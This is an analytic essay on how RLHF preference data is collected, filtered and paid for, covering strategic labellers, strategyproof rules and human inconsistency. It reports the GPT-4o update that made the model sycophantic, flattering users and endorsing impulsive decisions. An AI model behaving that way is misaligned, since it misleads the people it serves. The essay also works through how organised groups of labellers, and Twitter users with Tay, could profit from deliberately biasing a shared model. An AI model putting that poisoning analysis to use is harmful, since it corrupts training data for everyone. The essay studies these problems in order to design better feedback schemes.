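Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because reversing both the preferences and the planner gives an explanation that is about as simple and predicts the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that explanations like the habit one are simpler than any realistic account of a person's preferences and biases. This argument is mostly qualitative. A realistic account might be the simplest, but its reversed version would be about as simple.

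Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which can't be learned from observation. Cai and Li make two such assumptions in their method. The first is that attentiveness can't be negative, which excludes users who deliberately pick the worse response. The second is that all users share one win rate, which excludes careful users who favour the stronger model less often than others do.

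The first assumption seems reasonable for most users, so the practical question is how much harm it does if it is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely right. They work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from several standard models before the inferred preferences become wrong. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and more accurate models reduced those errors.

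### Careful users with unusual tastes

The second assumption is a problem when tastes differ. Suppose the stronger model wins 75% of careful comparisons and tends to write longer responses. A user who reads everything but often wants a short answer might pick the stronger model's response only half the time. The method would estimate this user's attentiveness at zero and discard their clicks. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a related method that scores annotators by how well they match an inferred true preference, so a careful annotator with unusual tastes can also be scored as unreliable.

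In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common annotator filters on two datasets that included known spammers. The filters often removed people who sincerely disagreed with the others. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators, whereas Cai and Li's main experiments remove 20% of users. Most spammers were indistinguishable from other annotators, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer rather than answer at random. The datasets contain ratings and survey answers, not choices between two models, so the best percentage to remove may be different in comparison mode.

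A developer who knows which users belong to a minority group may be able to protect their views. In simulations, *NUTMEG* (2025) recovered the correct labels for a majority and a minority that systematically disagreed, even though both groups included spammers and the minority supplied a quarter as much data. But some items may have too few minority labels to distinguish disagreement from spam, and a preference for short answers may not correspond to any group the developer knows about.

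Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators can change the majority verdict as well as the amount of noise. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this with a dataset on harmful prompts, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of them. The more consistent half of annotators had rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. They leave open whether this filtering produces a better reward model.

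### Simulating the clicks that users make

Cai and Li use their estimates to filter data. They don't build a direct mechanism, so the arguments and examples below about building one do not come from their paper.

A designer who copies people's behaviour may still reward lying, as in the two-labeller scheme. Suppose that users who slightly prefer a response click on it 60% of the time, and users who strongly prefer it click 90% of the time. The designer learns these rates exactly, asks users how strong their preferences are, and clicks for them at the matching rate. The trained model then gives each response as often as it was clicked. A user with a slight preference can gain by claiming a strong one. If this user accounts for half the clicks on a query, the lie makes their favourite response 15 percentage points more likely.

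The designer could remove this incentive by always clicking the preferred response on users' behalf, as in the random-labeller rule, but that requires no data on how they behave.

People who didn't exaggerate when clicking might start to when reporting how strong their preferences are, because exaggerating on a scale takes one false answer, while exaggerating through clicks means answering many comparisons differently. The revelation principle doesn't rule this out.

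Estimates would be more useful if users had known the scheme long enough to learn which answers worked best for them. If their clicks were close to best replies, users would gain little by lying to a designer who simulated those clicks. But the designer would still have to know which preferences produced which clicks.

Clicks alone don't reveal a user's strategy. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes a common approach that gives each annotator a single number for reliability or expertise. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this number typically multiplies the reward gap between two responses, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling the gap. A user who clicks on a response 90% of the time may value it 2.2 more than the alternative and click honestly, or value it only 1.1 more and click as if the gap were twice as large. If the user later reports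 a gap of 1.1, the designer won't know whether to click on the response for them 75% or 90% of the time.

The designer could ask some users about their preferences in a survey that doesn't affect the model, then compare their answers with their clicks. This would work if users believed that the survey had no effect on the model and had the same preferences in both settings. The designer would also have to assume that other users with the same preferences click in the same way. If the designer trained the model on the survey answers, users would again have a reason to exaggerate.

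### When users learn how the developer treats their clicks

Estimates of how users answer can also go out of date when people learn how a system uses their answers. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, had 657 people listen to songs on a custom music player. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second group 6.4, even though the player chose songs at random for everyone. The experiment shows that a short description of an algorithm can change the data it receives, although rating songs is different from comparing chatbot responses.

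Users who learned about the attentiveness filter could exploit it. In the earlier example, where 80% of users are attentive, the developer keeps the data of anyone who picks the stronger model's response at least 40 times out of 50. Careless users could pass by always choosing the longer response, if the stronger model usually writes more. Other users could behave normally on 40 queries and use the other ten to push the model in a direction they want. Cai and Li suggest rewarding attentive feedback with credit points or badges, which would give even users with no interest in the model a reason to fake attention.

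The filter can also give careful users a reason to lie. Suppose a user prefers the stronger model's response on 30 queries and the weaker model's shorter response on 20. If they click honestly, the developer discards all 50 clicks. If they falsely pick the stronger model's response on ten of those 20 queries, the developer keeps all 50, and 40 of them match the user's real preferences. Lying helps the user even if the developer trains the model to copy click frequencies, because the filter makes a person's influence depend on their answers.

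Keeping everyone's clicks avoids this problem, with limited distortion if careless users really do click at random. If 70% of careful users prefer one response and a fifth of all users click at random, that response gets 66% of the clicks on average. The random clicks narrow the majority's lead but don't tend to reverse it, and they give careful users no reason to hide an unusual preference.

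## Labellers who will use the model they help to train

Users who click in a chatbot's comparison mode earn nothing for it, and the payment schemes for hired labellers assume people who care only about money. Many people are somewhere in between. A programmer may rate coding answers for a wage and then use the finished assistant at work. We can write the utility of such a labeller-user as

u = pay + s × v(θ).

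Here v(θ) is how much the labeller-user values the trained model θ, on a scale from 0 for the worst model the developer might train to 1 for the best. The stake, s, is the amount of money the labeller-user would pay to get the best model instead of the worst.

A label can affect this utility through the labeller-user's pay, through a model that everyone shares, or through a version personalised for that person. A single label usually has very little influence on a shared model and much more on a personalised one.

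### Four cents against a share of the model

Suppose the developer's guideline tells labellers to favour short coding answers. One labeller, a programmer, can see which answer the guideline favours but wants an assistant that explains everything at length. The developer pays for agreement or for checked answers, which makes each honest label worth 4 cents more on average than a false one. It collects 30,000 labels and trains a model that gives long answers as often as labellers chose them. Switching one label changes the share of long answers by 1/30,000.

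If the programmer's stake is $1,000, a false label is worth 3.3 cents through its effect on the model. That is less than the 4 cents it costs, so honesty is optimal. If the stake is $2,000, a false label is worth 6.7 cents, so the programmer does better by lying.

The pay lost by lying equals the gain from lying when the stake is $1,200, which is 4 cents times 30,000. Honesty is therefore optimal for anyone whose stake is smaller than the sum of the pay margins on all the labels in the project, however many of those labels they supply. A programmer who supplies 300 labels would lose $12 in pay by lying on all of them and would gain $10 with the smaller stake or $20 with the larger one.

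Few people would pay $1,200 for longer answers, since that would buy five years of a $20 monthly subscription. But the limit is much lower for specialised topics. If only 500 labels determine how the model answers questions about one programming language, a stake of more than $20 makes lying worthwhile.

The influence of a label also depends on the training rule. Suppose the developer instead trains the model to give the kind of answer most labellers chose. One label then matters only if the other 30,000 are tied. A programmer who has no idea how the others lean, and considers every split equally likely, has a 1 in 30,001 chance of deciding the result, so the limit is still about $1,200. If the programmer knows that each of the others is equally likely to choose either answer, the chance of a tie rises to about 1 in 217 and the limit falls to about $9. If each of the others chooses short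 answers with 52% probability, the chance is less than one in a trillion, and almost no stake would justify giving up 4 cents. Labellers' beliefs about one another therefore matter again, even though the payments were meant to make honesty optimal.

### Why numbers don't protect against organised groups

With ten times as many labels and the same pay margin, the programmer would need a stake of more than $12,000 to gain by lying. Collecting more labels therefore protects a shared model from individual labellers who might lie, although the developer spends proportionally more on the margins.

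Groups are harder to deter from lying than individuals. Suppose 30 programmers each supply 100 of the 30,000 labels, and each has a stake of $1,000. A programmer who lies alone loses $4 in pay and gains $3.33. If all 30 lie, they control a tenth of the labels, so each still loses $4 but gains $100.

Each member gains 67 cents by secretly breaking the agreement, because going back to honest labelling while the others lie saves $4 and loses only $3.33. A loose group of strangers might therefore break it. An employer can keep its workers to the agreement if it can see their clicks or adds a dollar to their wages.

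An organisation that counts all its members' stakes gains $1 from each false label, because the label is worth 3.3 cents to each of 30 members. If the project had ten times as many labels, the organisation would gain 10 cents from each false one, which is still more than the 4 cents in lost pay. A single company can have the same incentive without having to coordinate members, for instance if it sells a product that the model might recommend. If the company's stake is $1 million, each false label in the original project is worth $33 to it.

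In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to be racist and sexist, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*). Feedback buttons also let people deliberately steer a shared model, so a developer needs to limit how much influence any one group can gain through them.

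### What an honest label reports

The programmer chose the answer he or she really preferred, which was a lie only because the developer had asked which answer fitted the guideline. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can have, and an honest answer means something different in each.

In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, and the designers may overrule them at will. In the evidence role, annotators help the designers learn a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or what a community thinks. In the authority role, annotators decide how the model should behave because they represent the people it affects, as a small legislature would.

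Suppose an answer quotes an offensive song lyric, and a labeller doesn't mind it but expects most people to. If the labeller is asked whether the community would find the answer offensive, they should say yes. If they are asked as a representative whether the model should be allowed to produce it, they can honestly say that it should. If they are asked whether the answer complies with company policy, neither their own view nor what they expect others to think is relevant.

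In a direct mechanism, people report their type, so the designer has to decide which of these things the type is. In all the strategyproof rules based on medians, votes and lotteries, it is what a person wants from the model. These rules suit the authority role, but they don't help a developer who wants the guideline applied, because a programmer who wants long answers does best under such a rule by reporting that preference.

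The payments used for hired labellers have the opposite limitation. Coyne argues that test questions with the designers' own answers suit the extension role, and that measuring agreement between annotators suits either that role or the role of giving evidence about facts. Neither suits annotators who represent a population, because its members can be expected to disagree. A labeller-user with a minority taste who is asked for a preference and paid for agreement may lose 4 cents a label by answering honestly. Here the labeller's stake in the model is a reason to be honest, but in the example only someone with a stake above $1,200 would give up the money.

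Real projects often leave the annotators' role unclear. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to their own preferences, and they treated less than 75% agreement with the researchers as a reason to reject an applicant. Yet they told annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying whose idea of harm to apply. In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers instead let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne suggests that unclear instructions may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. If so, some of the disagreement comes from honest annotators answering different questions.

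Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities: evidence for factual accuracy and offensiveness, authority for political controversies, and mainly extension for matters of style. This division would also help a developer see where a labeller's stake in the answer is a problem. A stake makes someone's reports about facts less reliable, but being affected by a decision is a common reason for having a say in it. Users who happen to click in a chatbot's comparison mode don't gain that authority by doing so, because Coyne requires the annotators to be a random or representative selection of the population.

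### People who know that they are training an AI

According to the stake formula, people will change their answers only if the effect on the model is worth more to them than the money they give up. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested how people behave when they know an AI will learn from their choices. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

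In five experiments, people who were told that their choices would train an AI proposer changed their behaviour to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), a press release from WashU, the researchers' university.

The team's 2023 paper describes two such experiments. Participants played 24 rounds as the responder, half with an AI and half with another person, and received offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. A webcam icon reminded participants in the training group that an AI was learning from their choices. The researchers drew one round at random and paid each participant 5% of what they had earned in it. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost 15 cents if that round was drawn, or about 0.6 cents on average.

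In the first experiment (213 people analysed), the training group expected to meet the AI in a later session with bonuses three times as large. This group rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did. The test statistics imply a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The groups did not clearly differ on offers of $4 or more.

Participants could have rejected unfair offers to get better ones later. To test this, the second experiment, which recruited 339 people, added a group who were told that only other people would encounter the AI they trained. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and Treiman and colleagues found no significant difference between it and the group who trained the AI for themselves. Both groups differed from the control group by about two thirds of a standard deviation.

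A developer can't assume, then, that labellers who will never use the model have no stake in it, because they may care how it treats other people. But the sums were tiny, and Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept unfair offers more often when more money is involved. Participants who trained the AI for others may also have hoped that others would do the same for them.

The participants may not have been planning at all. The researchers didn't ask about motives, and Kool suggests in the WashU release that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), a follow-up, supports this doubt. In its three experiments, people trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or others would make later. Accepting low offers would have earned them money at once and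 taught the AI to accept low offers from them in future, but they still rejected unfair offers. A designer who simulated the earnings-maximising strategy for these people would have accepted offers that they turned down.

When Treiman and colleagues invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before kept their changed behaviour. This complicates attempts to learn labellers' strategies by comparing their clicks with their answers to a survey that doesn't affect the model. People who have already labelled may bring their training habits to the survey, so the designer should survey them before they label or use different people.

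Other experiments found less concern for strangers. In Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval's *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (2022), people's choices trained an algorithm that would affect the payoffs of later participants. Knowing this made people more generous only when the algorithm might also harm the people training it. These results make it risky to rely on labellers' goodwill towards other users, though they don't directly contradict the ultimatum experiments, which involved different games and possible harms.

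Large numbers may weaken that goodwill too. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's decisions mattered to the trained algorithm. When responsibility was spread more widely, people showed less concern for others and the algorithms they trained favoured selfish decisions. The researchers rule out a change in incentives as the cause. If labellers respond similarly, adding more of them reduces what each can gain by lying but also gives each less reason to feel responsible for the model.

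### Training one's own recommendations

A label has far more influence on a personalised model than on a shared one. If the developer fits a user's version to 200 of that user's own comparisons, each might change it by 1/200, so a label is worth 5 cents to a user with $10 at stake. But the user has no other labellers to outvote and normally wants the model to reflect his or her preferences. The user would have reason to answer falsely only because training may infer the wrong preferences from a true answer.

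The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues also tested this kind of stake. The researchers told half of the listeners that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste. Listeners who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs on average and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more information.

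The effect was larger among people with more to gain. Listeners who used music-recommendation services more than once a week liked or disliked 4.7 more songs when they expected recommendations, compared with 1.5 more among less frequent users. The stake formula predicts this difference, though the estimates are imprecise.

Listeners who were told that the algorithm would give more weight to listening time rated three fewer songs than those who were told nothing about how it worked, even though their instructions didn't mention ratings. Cen and colleagues take this as a sign that people already expect music services to learn from ratings and click accordingly. Users' clicks therefore depend on what they believe the training rule is, even when the developer says nothing about it.

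The evidence for false ratings comes from a survey after the experiment, not from the counts, because people can rate more songs without lying. One participant hated a song by the punk band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others said they didn't give a thumbs-up to songs they liked, so that the service wouldn't fill their feeds with similar ones. Some kept several accounts or browsed privately to protect their recommendations. The researchers used ChatGPT to sort the answers. It classified about 47% of participants as definitely behaving strategically on the platforms they use, but its figures varied widely over ten runs.

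Users may therefore give a thumbs-up to a song they dislike or withhold one from a song they enjoy. Haupt, Podimata and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse this behaviour theoretically. According to Cen and colleagues' summary of the result, users exaggerate how much they differ from people with other tastes, and minorities are particularly affected.

An invented example shows why. Suppose 10% of listeners are jazz fans, and the service wants to find them. A current hit pleases 60% of jazz fans and 90% of everyone else. If everyone rates it honestly, 7% of the listeners who report liking it are jazz fans, compared with 31% of those who don't. A jazz fan who enjoys the hit therefore loses jazz recommendations by saying so. If all jazz fans withhold their likes, they make up 53% of the listeners who don't report liking the hit. The service becomes better at finding them but can no longer learn that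 most of them enjoy the hit.

Asking directly would work better here. A listener who could tell the service "I mostly want jazz, and I also enjoy this song" would have no reason to hide either fact, provided the service used the answer only to serve that listener. The designer wouldn't have to simulate the listener's clicks, because the false clicks were only a way of conveying this. The same would hold for a chatbot user who usually wants short answers but sometimes appreciates a long one. The argument fails if the developer has other aims, such as keeping people on the service longer, or if it also uses the answers to train the shared model.

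### When sincere approval misleads

Feedback can mislead a developer even if nobody is trying to influence the model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. In tests before the release, the small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it.

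Even users who don't rate strategically can train a model they don't want. Someone who shows a chatbot a business plan may sincerely enjoy being told that it is brilliant, and give a thumbs-up that accurately reflects that enjoyment. The same person may not want an adviser who praises every plan. A strategyproof rule would have collected the same ratings, because it only removes the incentive to misstate preferences and doesn't ensure that the ratings measure the relevant ones.

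Coyne leaves open whether confusion about annotators' roles partly explains sycophancy. The GPT-4o ratings at least fit that explanation. Users know best whether a reply pleased them, but their pleasure is weak evidence that the reply was correct or that the plan was good.

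## Whether people answer honestly when honesty is optimal

A strategyproof rule spares the developer from working out labellers' strategies, but only if labellers answer honestly. Economists have tested whether people do so under such rules in admissions systems and laboratories, where they can often tell what an honest report would be.

### Applicants who ranked a place without funding first

Since 2014, Israeli graduate programmes in psychology have admitted students through a central match. Each applicant submits a ranked list of places, and the system tries a lower choice only after the programmes above it have turned the applicant down. Asking for an unlikely place never hurts an applicant's chances further down the list, so ranking honestly is a dominant strategy.

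Some programmes offered places both with and without funding, and applicants ranked the two separately. The funding was prestigious and had no conditions attached, so hardly anyone could have preferred to go without it. In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place at a programme that also offered funded ones. Yet in 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one. The organisers had told applicants in many ways that honesty was best.

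Other lies, such as leaving out a favourite programme, would not show up in these lists. *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, the published version of the study, cites surveys that suggest such lies are also common.

Applicants whom no programme would accept were twice as likely to misreport in this way. Hassidim and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed a laboratory experiment. They estimated that a person was about three times as likely to submit a false list when given the lowest priority as when given the highest. They think most applicants who misreported had misunderstood the rules.

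Labellers who expect to be outvoted might make the same mistake. Suppose the blind labeller who wants screen-reader formatting clicks on the popular answer because the cause seems hopeless. Under the median rule, this turns a positive weight into a negative one, and if enough labellers do it, the formatting can lose a vote it would have won. Exaggeration doesn't cause this problem, because it leaves the signs of the weights unchanged.

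### Making honesty easy to recognise

Li (2017) proposed a stricter standard in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. A strategy is obviously dominant if, from any point where a person could first depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

A sealed second-price auction fails this test. Someone who values an item at $10 and bids $10 may get nothing, while a bid of $11 might win the item for $5. To see that honesty is still best, the bidder has to notice that a bid of $10 would also have won in that case. In a clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. If the same bidder leaves at $8, they gain nothing, which is also the worst that can happen if they stay until $10. They can see that staying is right without considering what the others might do.

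Li tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. In one game, each group shared out four cash prizes whose values everyone could see. Some groups submitted ranked lists, and a computer assigned the prizes in order of the players' priority. Other groups took turns picking a prize. Both versions give the same result if everyone plays well, but 36% of the games with lists and 7% of the games with turns had a different one.

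Larger prizes made little difference. When another 404 students played once for prizes of up to $15, the figures were 40% and 8%. Li also cites an experiment by Zhang and Levin in which 37% of similar games with lists went wrong.

The auctions showed the same contrast. In the first five rounds, the average gap between the closing price and the price that honest bidding would have produced was $8.04 with sealed bids and $3.19 with a clock. By the last five rounds, these gaps had fallen to $4.99 and $1.77. A winner who bid honestly could expect a profit of only about $4.

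Obviously strategyproof rules also require less trust. Li proves that they are exactly the rules a designer can carry out while making each participant only promises whose violation that participant could detect.

### Which labelling rule is easiest to see through

For a single feature, the median rule is a majority vote. Suppose three labellers vote on whether the model jokes. A labeller who wants jokes may get a solemn model after voting honestly, if the other two vote against jokes, or a joking model after lying, if the other two vote for them. So although honesty is dominant, it isn't obviously dominant. Asking the labellers in turn doesn't help, because the first to answer faces the same comparison.

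Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, prove that no version of median voting passes Li's test. Choosing the lowest or the highest of the voters' ideals does pass. The equivalent for jokes is to ask labellers in turn and let any of them veto jokes. A labeller who dislikes jokes guarantees a solemn model by using the veto, and one who likes jokes can only lose by using it. But one labeller's mild dislike would outweigh everyone else's wishes.

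Charges make it harder to see that honesty is optimal. A labeller may lose an output by honestly reporting its value, yet get it free by exaggerating if the others happen to want it too. Bade and Gonczarowski show that no obviously strategyproof auction of more than one good can both maximise welfare and charge losers nothing. Exaggeration also does more damage with charges than under the median rule, because it can select a worse output and raise the labeller's own charge. The sealed auction in Li's experiment is the simplest case of such a charge, and Hassidim and colleagues cite a laboratory study that found misreporting under a more general version.

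The randomly chosen labeller has the easiest decision if the developer makes the draw before anyone answers. Labellers who know that their answer will settle the query get the answer they prefer by choosing it. *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority* makes the same argument about people who pick objects in a random order. If the developer makes the draw after everyone has answered, labellers again have to reason case by case.

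This works best if labellers consider each query separately. A labeller who thinks about the whole model could imagine that the others will settle the remaining queries badly if she answers honestly and well if she lies, and honesty would then fail Li's test. Li similarly has to assume that students treated each round of a repeated game separately. The developer's promise must also be true, but a trained model might not copy the chosen labeller's answer on every query.

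Passing Li's test doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, compared four ways of rationing a limited amount among participants. An obviously strategyproof version did no better than asking people directly for their preferences. Giving people feedback on their reports before they were final improved results greatly.

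A developer could add such feedback to the median rule by letting labellers adjust their reported weight on humour and see whether the model changes. A labeller acting alone still could not gain by lying, though a group might use the feedback to coordinate.

### When payment details make reports less honest

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*) tested a payment rule that economists often use to elicit beliefs. They told students the chance that a red urn had been selected instead of a blue one, then asked them to report that chance. A student who reported a chance of q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue.

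If the true chance that the urn is red is 80%, an honest report wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% when it is blue, or 84% overall. A report of 70% wins 91% and 51% of the time, or 83% overall. The false report therefore lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point but raises it by 15 points in the worse case, when the urn is blue.

The researchers told every student that honest reports gave the best chance of winning. They varied what else the students saw, with about 60 students in each group:

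| Information about the payment | False reports, all questions | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Full details | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Full details and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Students who saw the full details tended to shift their reports towards 50%, as if hedging against the less likely urn. The calculator, which worked out the overall chance of winning, removed this tendency, but many reports were still false. In another group, students learned their chances of winning only after each round, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), a review by the same researchers, concludes that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage honesty.

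Some peer payments could create the same temptation. The earlier scheme turns "acceptable" into an 85% forecast that a colleague will accept the response, and "unacceptable" into a 60% forecast. If the developer pays by the urn formula, a labeller who likes the response and says so wins 87% of the time overall, but only 28% of the time when the colleague rejects it. A labeller who lies wins 81% of the time overall and 64% of the time when the colleague rejects it. A cautious labeller might lie, accepting the lower average in return for better odds if the colleague rejects the response.

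Paying for simple agreement gives labellers less opportunity to hedge this way, because they win only by matching a colleague. But the urn payment, like payment for agreement, made honesty best even for people who dislike uncertain pay, and students still hedged. A labeller who fully understands a peer payment may also have good reason to lie if they doubt that their colleagues are honest.

A developer could tell labellers that honesty pays best and provide the formula on request. When Danz and colleagues did this with the group that saw no figures, only one of the 60 students asked for details. This approach depends on labellers believing the developer, and the Israeli applicants show that a true assurance may not be enough.

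### Labellers with no settled preference

In the experiments on funding, prizes and urns, researchers could compare people's reports with an honest answer, but a labeller may not have one. For such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes, which are answers with no opinion behind them, from constructed preferences, which are opinions people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For instance, an annotator scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and 54 out of 100, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

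People may not recognise their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a study of preferences between texts, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In a human study reported in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. A strategyproof rule stops labellers from gaining by misreporting, but a developer can still change their answers through the wording of the task.

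Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of majority harm labels, but this probably overstates the effect of filtering. They used the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. For each prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority verdict, with 50 as the cut-off for harmful. Compared with drawing from all the annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11.

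Seventeen of the 150 prompts is 11%. The published figure is close to the sum of the two counts, which is 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The dataset was also deliberately weighted towards borderline prompts, whose verdicts flip most easily, so the share in ordinary data may be lower.

The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random prompts, so someone who sees a large difference between mild and serious threats to privacy can look inconsistent.

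### When averaging removes the noise

Noisy answers can still be useful when there are many of them. Suppose 100 labellers vote on a feature. Sixty have a real preference and split 32 to 28, and the other 40 choose at random. The random votes reverse the majority about 21% of the time, but only about 2% of the time with 1,000 labellers in the same proportions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality are probably sound.

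According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), averaging labels works only if each label is a noisy sample of the same stable target. Two pairs of prompts from the harm dataset show what happens when this condition holds and when it fails. The prompts in each pair make the same request in different words.

In one pair, about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points between the two wordings, but the changes largely cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. In the other pair, about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, a similar share (24%) changed their rating by that much, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Ninety-one people rated both versions, so the 15-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The wording shifted many of their ratings in the same direction, and adding more annotators would not remove that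 shift, only make the estimate of it more precise.

Averaging also fails when labellers are judging different things. If some take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean comforting, the average measures neither how informative a response is nor how comforting it is.

A developer can check for wording effects by asking the same thing in different ways. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest writing a second version of 10–15% of the items and showing the two versions to different annotators. This takes some skilled writing but no extra labels.
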